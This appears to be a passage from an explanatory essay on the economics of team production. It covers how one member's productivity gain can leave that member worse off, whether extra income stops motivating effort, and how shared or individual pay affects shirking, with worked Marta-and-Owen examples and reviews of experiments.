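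Fairness might also explain the puzzling behaviour of first players. In all three games, the second player's reward rose by 29% to 65%, while the first player's rose by only 2% to 14%. First players may have felt that the person who got the bigger raise should do the work, and could have felt this whether or not anyone was watching. Klor et al.'s simultaneous games count against this explanation, because the raises there were just as unequal but no reversal occurred. Giving both players the same percentage raise would separate the two motives better.

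These experiments assigned people to their partners and their pay. When people can choose where to work, lower rewards can also help by bringing motivated people together. Bauer, Kosfeld and von Siemens (2025) studied people who cared about producing something of social value and whose efforts were complementary. In their laboratory experiment, low incentives more than doubled production, but only when participants could choose between a low-incentive and a high-incentive environment. The gain came from who was on the team, whereas in Winter's model the same people change how they behave.

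## What happens when only one member becomes more productive?

New tools raised Marta's and Owen's capacity at the same time, and every animal could eat the extra low-hanging fruit. But people often improve one at a time, as when one member of a team takes a course. The team can then produce more while the person who improved ends up worse off, which is quite different from the outcome in the Company game.

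### A database for two

Suppose Marta and Owen each have one free day a week, which they divide between their own projects and a price database that both of them use. Person *i* keeps *x*ᵢ of the day and puts *g*ᵢ = 1 − *x*ᵢ into the database. A full day of Marta's work adds *a*₁ to it and a full day of Owen's adds *a*₂ (these are their capacities, not the shirker's fraction *a*), so its value is

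*G* = *a*₁*g*₁ + *a*₂*g*₂.

Each of them has utility ln *x*ᵢ + ln *G*. Moving a little time to the database costs 1/*x*ᵢ in private use and brings a gain of *a*ᵢ/*G*. The two are equal when *x*ᵢ = *G*/*a*ᵢ, and putting this into the formula for *G* gives *G* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 2*G*, or

*G* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/3.

This holds as long as neither member is more than twice as productive as the other. Beyond that, the less productive member contributes nothing and the other contributes half a day. Utility is ln *x* + ln *G* = ln(*xG*), so the product *xG* ranks outcomes in the same order as utility, and the table uses it as the payoff. Owen's productivity is 1 throughout.

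| Marta's productivity, *a*₁ | Marta's time on the database | Owen's time on the database | Database, *G* | Marta's payoff | Owen's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

At first Marta is half as productive as Owen and leaves the work on the database to him. Then she takes a course that doubles her productivity to 1. The database grows by a third, but her payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.444, while Owen's rises from 0.25 to 0.444. The training would make her better off only if it more than quadrupled her initial productivity.

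Her loss comes entirely from Owen's reaction. If he had kept giving half a day, she would have chosen to give a quarter of a day, and her payoff would have been 0.5625. But the more she adds, the less he needs to add, so he cuts his contribution to a third of a day.

If Marta and Owen both double their productivity, one from 0.5 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, neither changes how they spend the day, so the database and both payoffs double. Marta's course leaves her worse off because it changes her productivity relative to Owen's, which moves work from him to her.

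Buchholz and Sandler (2016) prove in *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy* that among contributors with the same income and tastes, the more productive ones end up with lower utility. They call this the "curse of being more productive". The result assumes that contributors would want at least as much of both the private and the shared good if they were richer. Everyone enjoys the same shared good, but an hour kept for private use takes more away from it when a productive person keeps it, so productive people keep fewer hours. In their three-person example, a day's work adds 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2 to the shared good, depending on the member. From least to most productive, the members contribute nothing, a sixth and four-ninths of what they have, and their payoffs are 0.28, 0.23 and 0.15.

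When Marta's productivity rises from 1 to 1.5, her payoff ends up lower than Owen's but slightly higher than it was before.

### When does the improver lose?

Economists have mostly studied this problem among countries that share a good such as a stable climate, rather than among colleagues. Ihori (1996), in *International public goods and contribution productivity differentials*, found that a highly productive country doesn't necessarily have high welfare when countries contribute voluntarily without cooperating.

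Ihori also found that subsidising another country can have a strongly paradoxical result, in which the giver gains and the receiver loses. In the database example, suppose both colleagues have a productivity of 1, and Owen takes over enough of Marta's other duties to give her back a tenth of the time she spends on the database. Contributing then takes less of her time, much as it would if her productivity rose. She does more and he does less, so his payoff rises from 0.444 to 0.476 while hers falls to 0.428.

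An unconditional gift works better. Suppose Marta's productivity is 1.5 and Owen gives her a tenth of a day. Her payoff rises from 0.463 to 0.482 and his from 0.694 to 0.723, because she can do more for the database with that time than he can. Ley proved in *Public-Good Productivity Differentials and Non-Cooperative Public-Good Provision* that small gifts to a more productive contributor benefit everyone in a group of any size, provided that both giver and receiver are contributing and each person's contribution grows in proportion to the time they put in. The result can fail if people become less productive the more they do, since the receiver may then produce no more with the extra time than the giver would have.

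Whether the improver loses also depends on how far private consumption can replace the shared good. *Is Technological Progress Pareto-Improving for a World with Global Public Goods?* (Hattori, 2005) shows that if the two are substitutable, technological progress may be "self-centered" (good for the country that makes it and bad for others), "self-sacrificing" (the reverse) or "self-defeating" (bad for all). If they are close complements, any progress benefits every country.

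Marta's course lowered her own payoff, but it would raise it if her projects and the database were complements. Suppose each colleague's projects are useful only with an equally good database, so that each payoff is the smaller of *x* and *G*. Both colleagues then set *x* equal to *G*, however productive they are, which gives *G* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/(1 + *a*₁ + *a*₂). When *a*₁ rises from 0.5 to 1, both payoffs rise from 0.6 to 0.667, and each person's time on the database falls from 0.4 to 0.33 of a day. Marta no longer has a reason to give up her own projects for the database, so no work moves from Owen to her.

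At the other extreme, every hour of private use is worth the same, however many hours a person already has. *A Paradox of Coalition Building in Public Good Provision* (Buchholz and Hattori, 2021) includes this case, which is much harsher for the member who improves. Let utility be *x* + √(2*G*). If both colleagues have a productivity of 1 and share the work equally, each gives a quarter of a day and has a payoff of 1.75. If Marta becomes 20% more productive, she builds so much of the database that Owen no longer finds it worth adding to, and he stops contributing. Her payoff falls to 1.6 and his rises to 2.2. She gains only if her productivity rises by more than 50%, or by more than 90% in a team of ten.

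In all these cases, the member who becomes more productive can lose only because colleagues cut back. Colleagues in the design studio had no reason to cut back, so a partner who became more capable there would gain, and so would everyone else.

The outcome also depends on how contributions combine. In *The Burden of Excellence*, Hattori and Yoshikawa (2025) study two rival firms whose investments raise demand for both, as with the American dairy processors' "Got Milk?" advertising. If the firms are equally good at production, the one that is worse at the shared investment earns more. This is more likely when only the larger investment counts. It doesn't happen when only the smaller one counts, because neither firm can then leave the investing to the other.

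### Choosing to stay unproductive

If becoming more productive can lower people's payoffs, they may avoid it even when it is free. Ley describes a 1994 model by Wolfgang Buchholz and Kai Konrad in which countries choose their technology first and their contributions second. The database example can use the same two stages. Suppose both colleagues start with a productivity of 0.5, and a free course would raise it to 1. Each chooses whether to take the course, then learns what the other chose before deciding how to spend the day. The table shows Marta's payoffs.

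| | Owen trains | Owen doesn't train |
|---|---|---|
| **Marta trains** | 0.444 | 0.250 |
| **Marta doesn't train** | 0.500 | 0.222 |

Deciding whether to train is a game of chicken, in which Marta and Owen each want to train only if the other doesn't. If they decide independently and utility is ln *x* + ln *G*, each trains with probability one half in the mixed equilibrium, although both would be better off if both trained than if neither did. The free-riding now occurs in the decision to train rather than in the work itself.

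Staying unproductive is useful to Marta because it helps commit her to neglecting the database. Her lack of skill is more convincing to Owen than a promise, which he wouldn't believe if he knew she'd want to work on the database anyway. Buchholz and Hattori add that a country that adopts better technology on its own may weaken its position in later negotiations, as earlier work had suggested.

Their own model is about a different loss, the break-up of cooperation among the other members. One large country has an income of 15, and five smaller ones have 10 each. Each country's payoff is its private consumption multiplied by the amount of the shared good. The large country first chooses its technology, then the others decide whether to act as a coalition, and finally all the countries contribute.

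Suppose a new technology would make the large country four times as productive. If it keeps the old technology, the other five countries form a coalition and give 5 each. The shared good is then 25, and the large country contributes nothing and gets 15 × 25 = 375. If it adopts the new technology, the other five do better by contributing nothing than by cooperating. The large country then gives 7.5 and produces 30, but its payoff is 225, so it keeps the old technology. If the five could not form a coalition, the large country would get 86 with the old technology and would adopt the new one. Being able to form a coalition therefore reduces the shared good from 30 to 25.

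Buchholz and Hattori apply this to a team in which all members but one have agreed to work harder. A manager who replaces that person with someone more skilled may cause the agreement to collapse and lower the team's performance. In their example, this happens if the newcomer is twice as productive, because the newcomer alone then produces 15, while the coalition had produced 25. It doesn't happen if the newcomer is four times as productive. The risk is therefore limited to moderately better replacements who stay outside the agreement.

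### A reason not to learn

In *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (2013), the computer scientist Lior Seeman applies similar reasoning to two students with a joint assignment. It has ten questions, each of which requires the answer to the one before, and the students can't exchange work before the deadline. Each student gets a point for every question that either of them solves, so if one solves six and the other ten, both get ten points.

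Each question takes the stronger student effort worth 0.1 points. The same is true for the weaker student on the first seven questions, but each of the last three takes effort worth 1.1 points, which is more than it earns, so the weaker student will never go past question seven. The stronger student can either do nothing and get 7 points, or solve all ten and get a net 9. In the only equilibrium, the stronger student solves all ten questions and the weaker one gets 10 points without doing any work.

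Suppose the weaker student learns enough to solve every question at a cost of 0.1 each. The old equilibrium remains, but there is now a second one in which the roles are reversed and the student who improved gets 9. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each student solves all ten questions with a probability of 90% and none otherwise, for an average payoff of 9. The student who improved gains nothing from learning in any of these equilibria and loses a point in two of them.

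How much this discourages learning depends on what else the knowledge is good for. The example counts only one assignment, not the exam, later courses or any pleasure in understanding the subject. In addition, the student loses only if the pair switches to a different equilibrium, and two people with settled habits might not switch.

Seeman has another example without this second weakness. One player has a choice that is best whatever the opponent does, and the payoffs are 3 for that player and 1 for the opponent. A subsidy of 2 for the player's other option makes that option best instead. The opponent can foresee this and also switches. In the only equilibrium, the player now gets 0 and the opponent gets 2, so the player would have done better to refuse the subsidy.

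Seeman proves that improving never hurts a player who starts in a two-player game where one's gain is always the other's loss. The opponent was already doing as much damage as possible, so a change in the opponent's behaviour can't make things worse. Improving can hurt a player only if the opponent was doing something useful for the player and might stop.

For the same reason, a member can gain by learning in secret. If Owen doesn't know about Marta's course and keeps giving half a day, she gets 0.5625 instead of 0.5. Seeman shows how people might go further and feign weakness. A school gives its students a ten-question test and places anyone who solves at least seven in an honours class. Every correct answer earns an hour off, worth 1 to the student. A moderately able student could solve all ten with little effort, but the honours class would demand hard work for the same reward as the regular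 class. Such a student gets 101 by solving all ten and 106 by stopping at six. The school mistakes these students for slow ones and never finds out, because everyone it places in the honours class passes.

### Two able colleagues

The choice of partner can also affect how hard people work. *On Broadway and strip malls* (Bel, Smirnov and Wait, 2012) compares a "complementary" pair of workers, who have a natural synergy, with an "independent" pair, who don't. In Winter's theorem, "complementary" meant that each worker's effort made the other's more valuable. Here it means that the pair produces something extra at any given level of effort, but the extra amount shrinks as they work harder. For example, two old colleagues coordinate easily without trying, so their advantage over two strangers shrinks when both pairs make an effort to understand each other.

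Two further conditions matter. Nobody can write a contract about effort, and the workers and the owner bargain over what they have produced only after the work is done. In one of the paper's examples, a worker who makes an effort of *e* produces 2*e* at a cost of *e*². Complementary workers also produce a synergy of

*S* = 3β[1.1 − (*e*₁ + *e*₂)²],

where β measures its strength. Each worker ends up with half of his or her own output and a third of the synergy, and the owner gets the rest. A worker's payoff is therefore *e*ᵢ + *S*/3 − *e*ᵢ². Independent workers choose an effort of ½. Complementary ones choose 1/(2 + 4β), because working harder eats into the synergy.

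| | Independent pair | Weak synergy (β = 0.1) | Stronger synergy (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per worker | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Output | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.83 |
| Each worker's payoff | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Owner's payoff | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Combined payoff | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.60 |

Both complementary pairs produce less than the independent pair, despite their synergy. A much stronger synergy (β = 1) would outweigh the lost effort, giving an output of about 3.6. The workers always prefer a complementary partner because they share the synergy and exert less effort. The owner does not benefit from the saved effort, so tends to prefer independent workers. The owner would separate both complementary pairs, which raises the combined payoff with the weaker of the two synergies but lowers it with the stronger.

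Bel and colleagues interpret the independent pair as one high-ability and one low-ability worker, and the complementary pair as two high-ability workers. The mathematics doesn't quite support this, because a worker produces the same amount alone in either pair. If the mixed pair included someone less productive, it would lose some of its lead. The model better describes familiarity, and they use it that way to explain why firms rotate staff.

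A study of Broadway shows from 1877 to 1990, by Brian Uzzi and Jarrett Spiro, found that success increased with the number of team members who had worked together before, but only up to a point. Uzzi and Spiro attributed this to the fresh ideas that newcomers bring, so the finding doesn't show that effort was the cause. In experiments by Stroebe and others in 1996, which bear more directly on ability, teams solving complex problems did better when their able members believed they had a weaker partner.

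### When one colleague gets better tools

In the database example, the person who improved ended up worse off, but the pair's output rose. In the Company game, an improvement shared by all members can lower both output and everyone's payoff. The difference is partly due to the kind of reward, because when satiated workers share pay, even an individual improvement can reduce output.

If only Marta in the original story gets better tools, she makes 11.5 units with effort and 5.75 without, while Owen still makes 10 or 5. Marta does better by working, whatever Owen does. When she works, Owen gets 8.25 by shirking and only 8 by working, because he has no use for pay above 10. The only equilibrium is therefore for Marta to work and Owen to shirk, so poor coordination is not the cause. Output falls from 20 to 16.5 and Marta's payoff from 8 to 6.25, while Owen's rises from 8 to 8.25.

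Owen would therefore be glad if Marta accepted the new tools, but she would rather refuse them. When both received better tools, both would have preferred the old ones.

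## How well do the assumptions and predictions fit the evidence?

No published experiment seems to have tested the Company game's main prediction directly. A direct test would pay people partly for their own output and partly for their colleagues', raise everyone's production capacity, and measure the change in output and payoffs. The experiments on incentive reversal changed rewards and effort costs, not capacity. Vacus and Korman support the prediction with proofs for two workers and simulations of four. They also simulated a utility function with a cut-off like Marta and Owen's, and payoffs fell in that case too. But they note that some other utility functions that level off don't have this effect.

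Researchers have tested many of the theory's pieces separately, though, usually with other questions in mind.

### Does extra pay stop mattering?

Vacus and Korman justify their utility function with a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. The survey asked yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day. Average emotional well-being rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, but people's ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising. If workers consider their lives as a whole when deciding how hard to work, the study gives no reason to expect their utility to level off.

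In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) looked for the plateau with a finer measure. When prompted on their phones at random moments, 33,391 employed American adults reported how they felt on a continuous scale, 1.7 million times in all. Their well-being rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement. The slope was 0.109 for incomes up to $80,000 and 0.110 above that. Killingsworth suspects that the earlier plateau came from using yes-or-no questions. In the studies that found a plateau, well over 80% of high earners' answers about positive feelings were already the happiest available, so their scores could hardly rise.

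Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) then reanalysed the phone data in *Income and emotional well-being* and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20%. At the 15th percentile of happiness, doubling income went with a gain of about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale for incomes below $100,000, but only about 0.2 points for incomes above it. At the 85th percentile, the gains were larger above $100,000 than below it.

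Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' analysis doesn't establish that money stops helping unhappy people at $100,000, as Rohrer and Wenz (2024) explain in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*. The least happy 15% of people on $200,000 may have different problems from the least happy 15% on $50,000, and might not have been in the bottom 15% at the lower income. The analysis also didn't adjust for other differences between richer and poorer people, so it can't show what a raise would do for anyone.

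Other evidence for a plateau in the same data depends on how researchers fit the curve. A 2024 study by Bennedsen put the plateau at around $200,000, but the fitted curve jumped at that income, which would mean that one more dollar suddenly changed how people felt. When *Connecting the dots* (Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe, 2026) ruled out jumps, well-being kept rising above $200,000. The best-fitting bend moved to $500,000, with only one income bracket above it. A later study by Killingsworth included people richer than that. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 among people on low incomes and close to 6 among the very wealthy, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*.

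The logarithmic pattern matters because logarithmic utility is exactly the boundary at which better tools stop encouraging a lone worker and start discouraging them. The same boundary applies to a team whose output is certain. Each worker's pay is then capacity γ times a number *w* that depends only on who makes an effort. Its utility is

ln(γ*w*) = ln γ + ln *w*.

Higher capacity adds the same amount to every payoff in the game, so it doesn't change how workers' options compare. Workers behave as before, and output and payoffs both rise, whatever the own-output weight. If workers also have other income, such as savings or a partner's salary, higher capacity makes effort more attractive, because the other income makes pay a smaller part of what they live on.

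In the example with fixed roles, Vacus and Korman's exponential function is already well past this boundary when payoffs first drop, at a capacity of 1.78. If both workers succeed at that capacity, each has a relative risk aversion of about 3.6, while Chetty's average estimates from labour supply were all below one.

If the bend at the 15th percentile did describe real people, effort that doubled their pay would be worth about four-fifths less to them once they earned more than $100,000 without it. That could easily be enough to make them stop making an effort, but they would be a minority in most teams. If a fifth of a workforce stopped making an effort and still produced half as much as before, output would fall by a tenth, and a capacity increase of just over 11% would make up for it. Output would fall by a large amount only if the team were made up mostly of such people.

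All of this assumes that feelings show what motivates people to work, which may not be true. Income is also only weakly related to happiness. Its correlation with average happiness in the phone data was 0.09, and Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

### Do people work less when they have more?

People's choices about work are more direct evidence. If output is capacity times effort, a 20% rise in capacity reduces output only if total effort falls by more than a sixth. In the Company game, shirkers still produce something, so a larger share of workers has to stop making an effort before output falls. If everyone works at first and a shirker makes half as much as a producer, more than a third must stop. In Marta and Owen's mixed equilibrium, each makes no effort half the time.

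Under shared pay, a colleague's output brings a worker money they didn't have to work for. Lotteries show how people respond to such money. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist, Matthew Notowidigdo and Robert Östling (2017) studied Swedish lottery players and found that winners earned only about 1 krona a year less from work for every 100 kronor they won.

Cash payments have a similar effect. In a trial that Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Those who got the larger payments worked one or two hours a week less than the others. Their own earnings also fell, but by less than a fifth of what the payments added.

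People work somewhat less when they have more, as Vacus and Korman's theory requires. But a windfall leaves the reward for effort unchanged, whereas better tools usually increase it. People would therefore cut back less after becoming more productive than after a windfall.

The history of working hours is the longest record of the effect of productivity itself. Boppart and Krusell found that hours have fallen by a little under half a percent a year, halving over about 150 years. If productivity grows by 2% a year, it increases almost twentyfold in that time, so output per worker still rises almost tenfold. People have taken some of the gain as free time, but far from all of it.

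These are averages over whole economies, and most of the people in them weren't sharing pay with a few colleagues. Most could also reduce their hours gradually, which workers in the Company game can't do. A particular team could still behave like Marta and Owen, but only if its members responded far more strongly than people usually do or couldn't cut back a little at a time.

### Do people slack when colleagues produce more?

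Satiation makes colleagues' efforts substitutes, which implies that people put in less effort when a colleague produces more, whereas they should put in more if their efforts are complements.

Supermarket cashiers have an opportunity to free-ride, since customers who avoid a slow cashier join a colleague's queue. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti (2009) examined how fast cashiers worked alongside different colleagues. According to the summary in *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2022), slower cashiers tried to catch up with faster ones when they were within sight of each other, but there was no gain when they couldn't monitor each other. Satiation predicts the opposite, but the cashiers earned an hourly wage, so a fast colleague didn't raise their pay. The finding therefore shows that social pressure can work against free-riding, but it doesn't rule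 out satiation.

Baseball provides evidence of both kinds of response. Eric Gould and Eyal Winter studied professional players' performance from 1970 to 2003. A team usually needs several good hits in a row to score, so one batter's success makes the next one's more valuable. Good pitching stops the other team from scoring, which can partly make up for weak batting. Gould and Winter found that players batted better when their teammates batted well, but worse when their team had good pitchers. Pitchers did better when their team's other pitchers were good, and their team's batting did not affect their performance.

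The batters' response to good pitching is similar to Owen's response to Marta's output, but it comes from how a team wins games rather than from players having enough money. Peer pressure doesn't easily explain it either, because that should make players try harder when any of their teammates do.

Even workers who slack when a colleague produces more won't necessarily slack more as capacity rises. Suppose two workers split their output equally, a shirker makes half as much as a producer, and utility is logarithmic in a worker's share. Effort then raises the utility of that share by 0.29 if the colleague produces and by 0.41 if the colleague shirks, so their efforts are substitutes. These gains are the same at every capacity, so better tools don't change what either worker does. Testing Vacus and Korman's prediction therefore requires changing everyone's capacity, not just giving someone a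 more productive colleague.

People can't easily see what a remote colleague is doing. Saral (2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to work remotely or in an office-like setting. Location alone did not affect productivity, but in teams that shared revenue, people in the office-like setting made less effort when more of their partners were remote. They may have expected remote partners to do less and not wanted to make up the difference. If so, their efforts were complements, because they worked less when they expected less from others.

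### What happens when contributions become more productive?

In laboratory games about shared goods, experimenters can set the productivity of contributions exactly. In a typical game, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to contribute to a common fund. A token is worth 1 to someone who keeps it, but pays *m* to every member of the group if contributed. If *m* is 0.4, a contributed token earns the group 1.6 but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a selfish person contributes nothing.

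Raising *m* makes every contribution more productive. If everyone contributes *g* tokens, each person's payoff is 20 − *g* + 4*mg*. If people contribute 10 tokens each when *m* is 0.4, each earns 26. If *m* then rises to 0.6, payoffs fall only if people cut their contributions by more than about 57%, to less than about 4.3 tokens each.

People usually contribute more instead. Mark Isaac and James Walker found this in 1988 by varying *m* and the size of the group separately, and Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 review of such experiments found the same pattern. When people contribute more and each contribution is worth more, the average payoff rises.

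This result fits Vacus and Korman's theory better than it may seem to, because the experiments pay out every token at the same rate, as in the version of the Company game without satiation, where payoffs never fall as capacity rises. The sums are also far too small for anyone to feel that they have enough money. Experimenters could create satiation by making each additional token worth less cash than the last, and then raise everyone's capacity.

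*Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025) reports an experiment in which the productivity of contributions also varied. Over 600 participants played in pairs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, each partner first decided whether to pay a cost *c* to increase the pair's skill by *b* for the rest of the game. Each then chose between a safe individual task and a team task, which paid according to the pair's accumulated skill, but only if both chose it.

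If the partners always choose the team task, an investment with *k* rounds left earns each of them *kb*. It benefits the pair if 2*kb* is at least the cost *c*, but it benefits the investor only if *kb* is at least *c*. If *c* is 6 and *b* is 1, investing benefits the pair when at least three rounds are left, but a selfish player invests only when at least six are left. Self-interest therefore leads to too little investment in three rounds. If *b* is 2, these thresholds fall to two and three rounds, so self-interest leads to too little investment in only one round.

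Gill and colleagues found that participants did invest less than would have been best for the pair. But they invested more when each investment added more skill, and more pairs then achieved the best possible result. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to giving a whole team better tools, since a higher *b* made both partners' investments more productive. But its design favours cooperation more than the Company game does, because a partner who invests makes the team task more rewarding to choose, and further earnings don't become less valuable as skill increases.

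In another experiment, higher productivity and more shirking did go together. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Free riding, democracy, and sacrifice in the workplace*, put people in teams of three that shared revenue from a collaborative task. Anyone could stop working and play Tetris instead. Some teams voted on whether to reduce the return from shirking, while for others this was decided at random. The voting teams produced more per minute of work but spent more time shirking, and their total output was no lower than that of the other teams.

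That outcome is weaker than Vacus and Korman's effect because output didn't drop. The cause was also different. Kamei and Tabero's participants became more productive by working harder, and they probably shirked more because the extra effort tired them out, which better tools wouldn't normally do.

### Does team pay make people shirk?

Several firms have introduced team pay in ways that let researchers measure its effects. If employees in these firms shirk very little, that wouldn't contradict the Company game, because Marta and Owen didn't shirk until they got better tools. But if team pay often works well, people may be less inclined to free-ride than the game assumes.

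*Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised experiment in a German bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees. From April to June 2014, half the shops could earn a team bonus for exceeding their sales targets. The bonus raised sales and customer visits by around 3% and wages by 2.3% on average. Each dollar of bonus brought in an extra $3.80 of sales and $2.10 of operating profit. The chain then extended the bonus to all its shops, and those that had not been offered it before caught up.

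The average shop had seven workers, so someone who helped to increase sales received only a small part of the resulting bonus. If anything, the bonus worked better in larger shops, where free-riding should have been worse. It also had a larger effect in areas with expensive property. Friebel and colleagues think faster service was more valuable in those areas, where demand fluctuates more and customers are less willing to wait. If so, employees responded more strongly where their effort was worth more, which is the opposite of what happens to Marta and Owen.

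For tax reasons, the chain excluded employees with small part-time jobs, about 30% of the staff, from the bonus. The bonus had less effect where these employees did more of the work, and above a certain level it had none. This suggests that employees' efforts were complements, meaning that those who could earn the bonus had less reason to work hard when their colleagues didn't. It also suggests that peer pressure has limits, since the eligible employees evidently couldn't persuade the others to work harder.

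The gains were larger at a manufacturer of heavy earth-moving machines. *Does Group-Based Incentive Pay Lead To Higher Productivity?* (Frederiksen, Hansen and Manchester, 2022) compares two of its plants, one of which switched from fixed pay to rewards for improvements by the worker's department and the firm. Performance there rose by 19% relative to the other plant. Three-quarters of the increase came from existing workers and the rest from changes in who worked there. The researchers report in a VoxEU column that almost all workers made more effort. However, only one plant switched, so anything else that happened there at the same time could have affected the result.

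Group pay doesn't always have such uniform effects. The same column describes Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan's study of a garment factory, where some teams averaged more output after the change than their best member had produced before it, and others averaged less than their worst member had.

All these firms changed how they paid people, rather than keeping the same scheme while everyone's capacity rose. Most also moved from fixed pay to team pay, which gives people more reason to work. In the Company game, the concern is instead that sharing gives people less reason to work than pay based only on their own output would.

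Freeman and colleagues tested that comparison with 248 students at Zhejiang University. The students moved as many sliders as they could to the middle of a computer screen. Each worked independently but had a partner whose progress they could see. In some pairs the partners split their earnings equally, in others each student kept their own, and in others the better performer took everything.

| Pay rule | Share of pairs that met their output target |
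|---|---|
| Equal split | 72% |
| Each keeps own earnings | 64% |
| Winner takes all | 56% |

These percentages are for pairs that received nothing unless they met a target. Across all pairs, people produced significantly more under an equal split than under winner-takes-all. They also produced slightly more than when they were paid for their own work, but that difference wasn't significant. The advantage came from the less able partners, who Freeman and colleagues suggest would have felt guilty about letting a better partner down.

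This is close to comparing an own-output weight of one-half with a weight of one, and the lower weight did no visible harm. But the slider task may not be a sensitive test, because other researchers have found that people move roughly the same number of sliders whatever they earn. If so, halving the reward for effort would have little effect even on selfish people. Vandegrift and Yavas (2011) used a different task in *An experimental test of behavior under team production* and also found no significant overall difference between paying people for the accuracy of their own forecasts and for the team's average accuracy.

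Free-riding occurs in some settings. In an online labour market with over 2,000 workers, Tobias Werner found that people responded to incentives to let someone else volunteer for a task, although they were no less likely to volunteer in larger teams.

### What if colleagues care about each other?

The stronger guilt and loyalty are, the more they could protect a team from the effects of better tools. *Letting Down the Team*, by Babcock, Bedard and colleagues, estimated their strength in two field experiments. People chose their effort as if a dollar for their teammate was worth two-thirds as much to them as a dollar for themselves in one experiment, and twice as much in the other.

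Suppose that Marta and Owen each add a fraction θ of the other's payoff to their own when they decide whether to work. With the new tools, if Owen works, Marta gains 1 by shirking but costs him 1. If he shirks, she gains 1 by working and benefits him by 3. The formula for the mixed equilibrium then gives

*p*\* = (1 + 3θ)/(2 + 2θ)

for values of θ up to 1. Above that, both always work. The table leaves the concern itself out of their payoffs, so they are comparable with the earlier ones.

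| Concern for colleague, θ | Probability of working | Pair's average output | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 18.0 | 7.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 20.0 | 7.78 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 22.8 | 7.98 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 24.0 | 8.00 |

With the old tools, output was 20 and each payoff was 8. The two therefore need to care only a fifth as much about each other as about themselves to keep output from falling. At the lower of Babcock and colleagues' estimates, output rises by 14% and payoffs fall by only 0.02. But the people in their experiments had repeated chances to interact. Strangers in a large workforce, for whom the mixed equilibrium is most plausible, may care much less about each other.

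## How should pay be designed when capacity is rising?

The obvious remedy is to pay each worker only for their own output. Payoffs then can't fall as capacity rises, because nobody loses anything when a colleague shirks. With the new tools, Marta and Owen in the original story would each have a payoff of 8 from working and 6 from shirking. Both would work, and the pair would make 24 units instead of an average of 18.

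The firm wouldn't have to go that far. If the own-output weight is *s*, someone who shirks while the other works receives γ(1 − *s*/2). Working gives a payoff of 8, so for capacities between 10 and 16 both keep working as long as

*s* > 2 − 16/γ.

At a capacity of 10, any weight above 0.4 is enough, which is why an equal split worked with the old tools. The weight has to exceed two-thirds at 12 and six-sevenths at 14. Above 16, even a weight of one isn't enough. A firm that keeps improving its tools would therefore have to keep revising its pay rule.

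### When pay also depends on luck

Marta and Owen's story involves no chance, but in the Company game a worker who does everything right still sometimes produces nothing, and sharing reduces the loss. The table shows the effect of different own-output weights in the two-worker game with exponential utility, *h* = *a* = ½ and *c* = 0.07. It uses the mixed equilibrium where the workers are in a game of chicken.

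| Own-output weight, *s* | Shirking begins at a capacity of | Nobody works above | Payoff just before shirking begins | Payoff at a capacity of 2.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 1.78 | 2.18 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 1.94 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Payoffs fall under each of the first three rules and rise under the last, but workers are still worst off under the last. At a capacity of 2.18, neither worker makes an effort with a weight of 0.6 or with a weight of one, so output is the same, each receives 0.545 on average, and only the risk differs. With a weight of one, there is no sharing, and a worker gets 1.09 half the time and nothing the other half. With a weight of 0.6, a worker gets nothing only when both fail, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise receives 0.44, 0.65 or 1.09. Pay is worth 0.55 to the worker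 with this sharing and 0.44 without it.

Ending the sharing doesn't even delay shirking here. A higher own-output weight gives workers less of their colleague's output, so they value extra pay more. It also gives them more of what they produce without effort, so they value extra pay less. These effects nearly cancel out, but only because the cost of effort is about 0.07. If it were 0.05, shirking would begin at a capacity of 2.47 with a weight of 0.6 and 2.18 with a weight of one, so sharing would keep people working up to a higher capacity. If it were 0.11, workers with a weight of 0.6 would never make an effort, while workers paid only for their own output would do so at capacities between 0.40 and 1.12.

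Once capacity reaches 2.18 and nobody makes an effort, pay that depends on output adds risk without motivating anyone. If the employer can bear that risk, a steady wage of 0.545 would be better than either rule. It would cost the same on average and be worth 0.66 to each worker.

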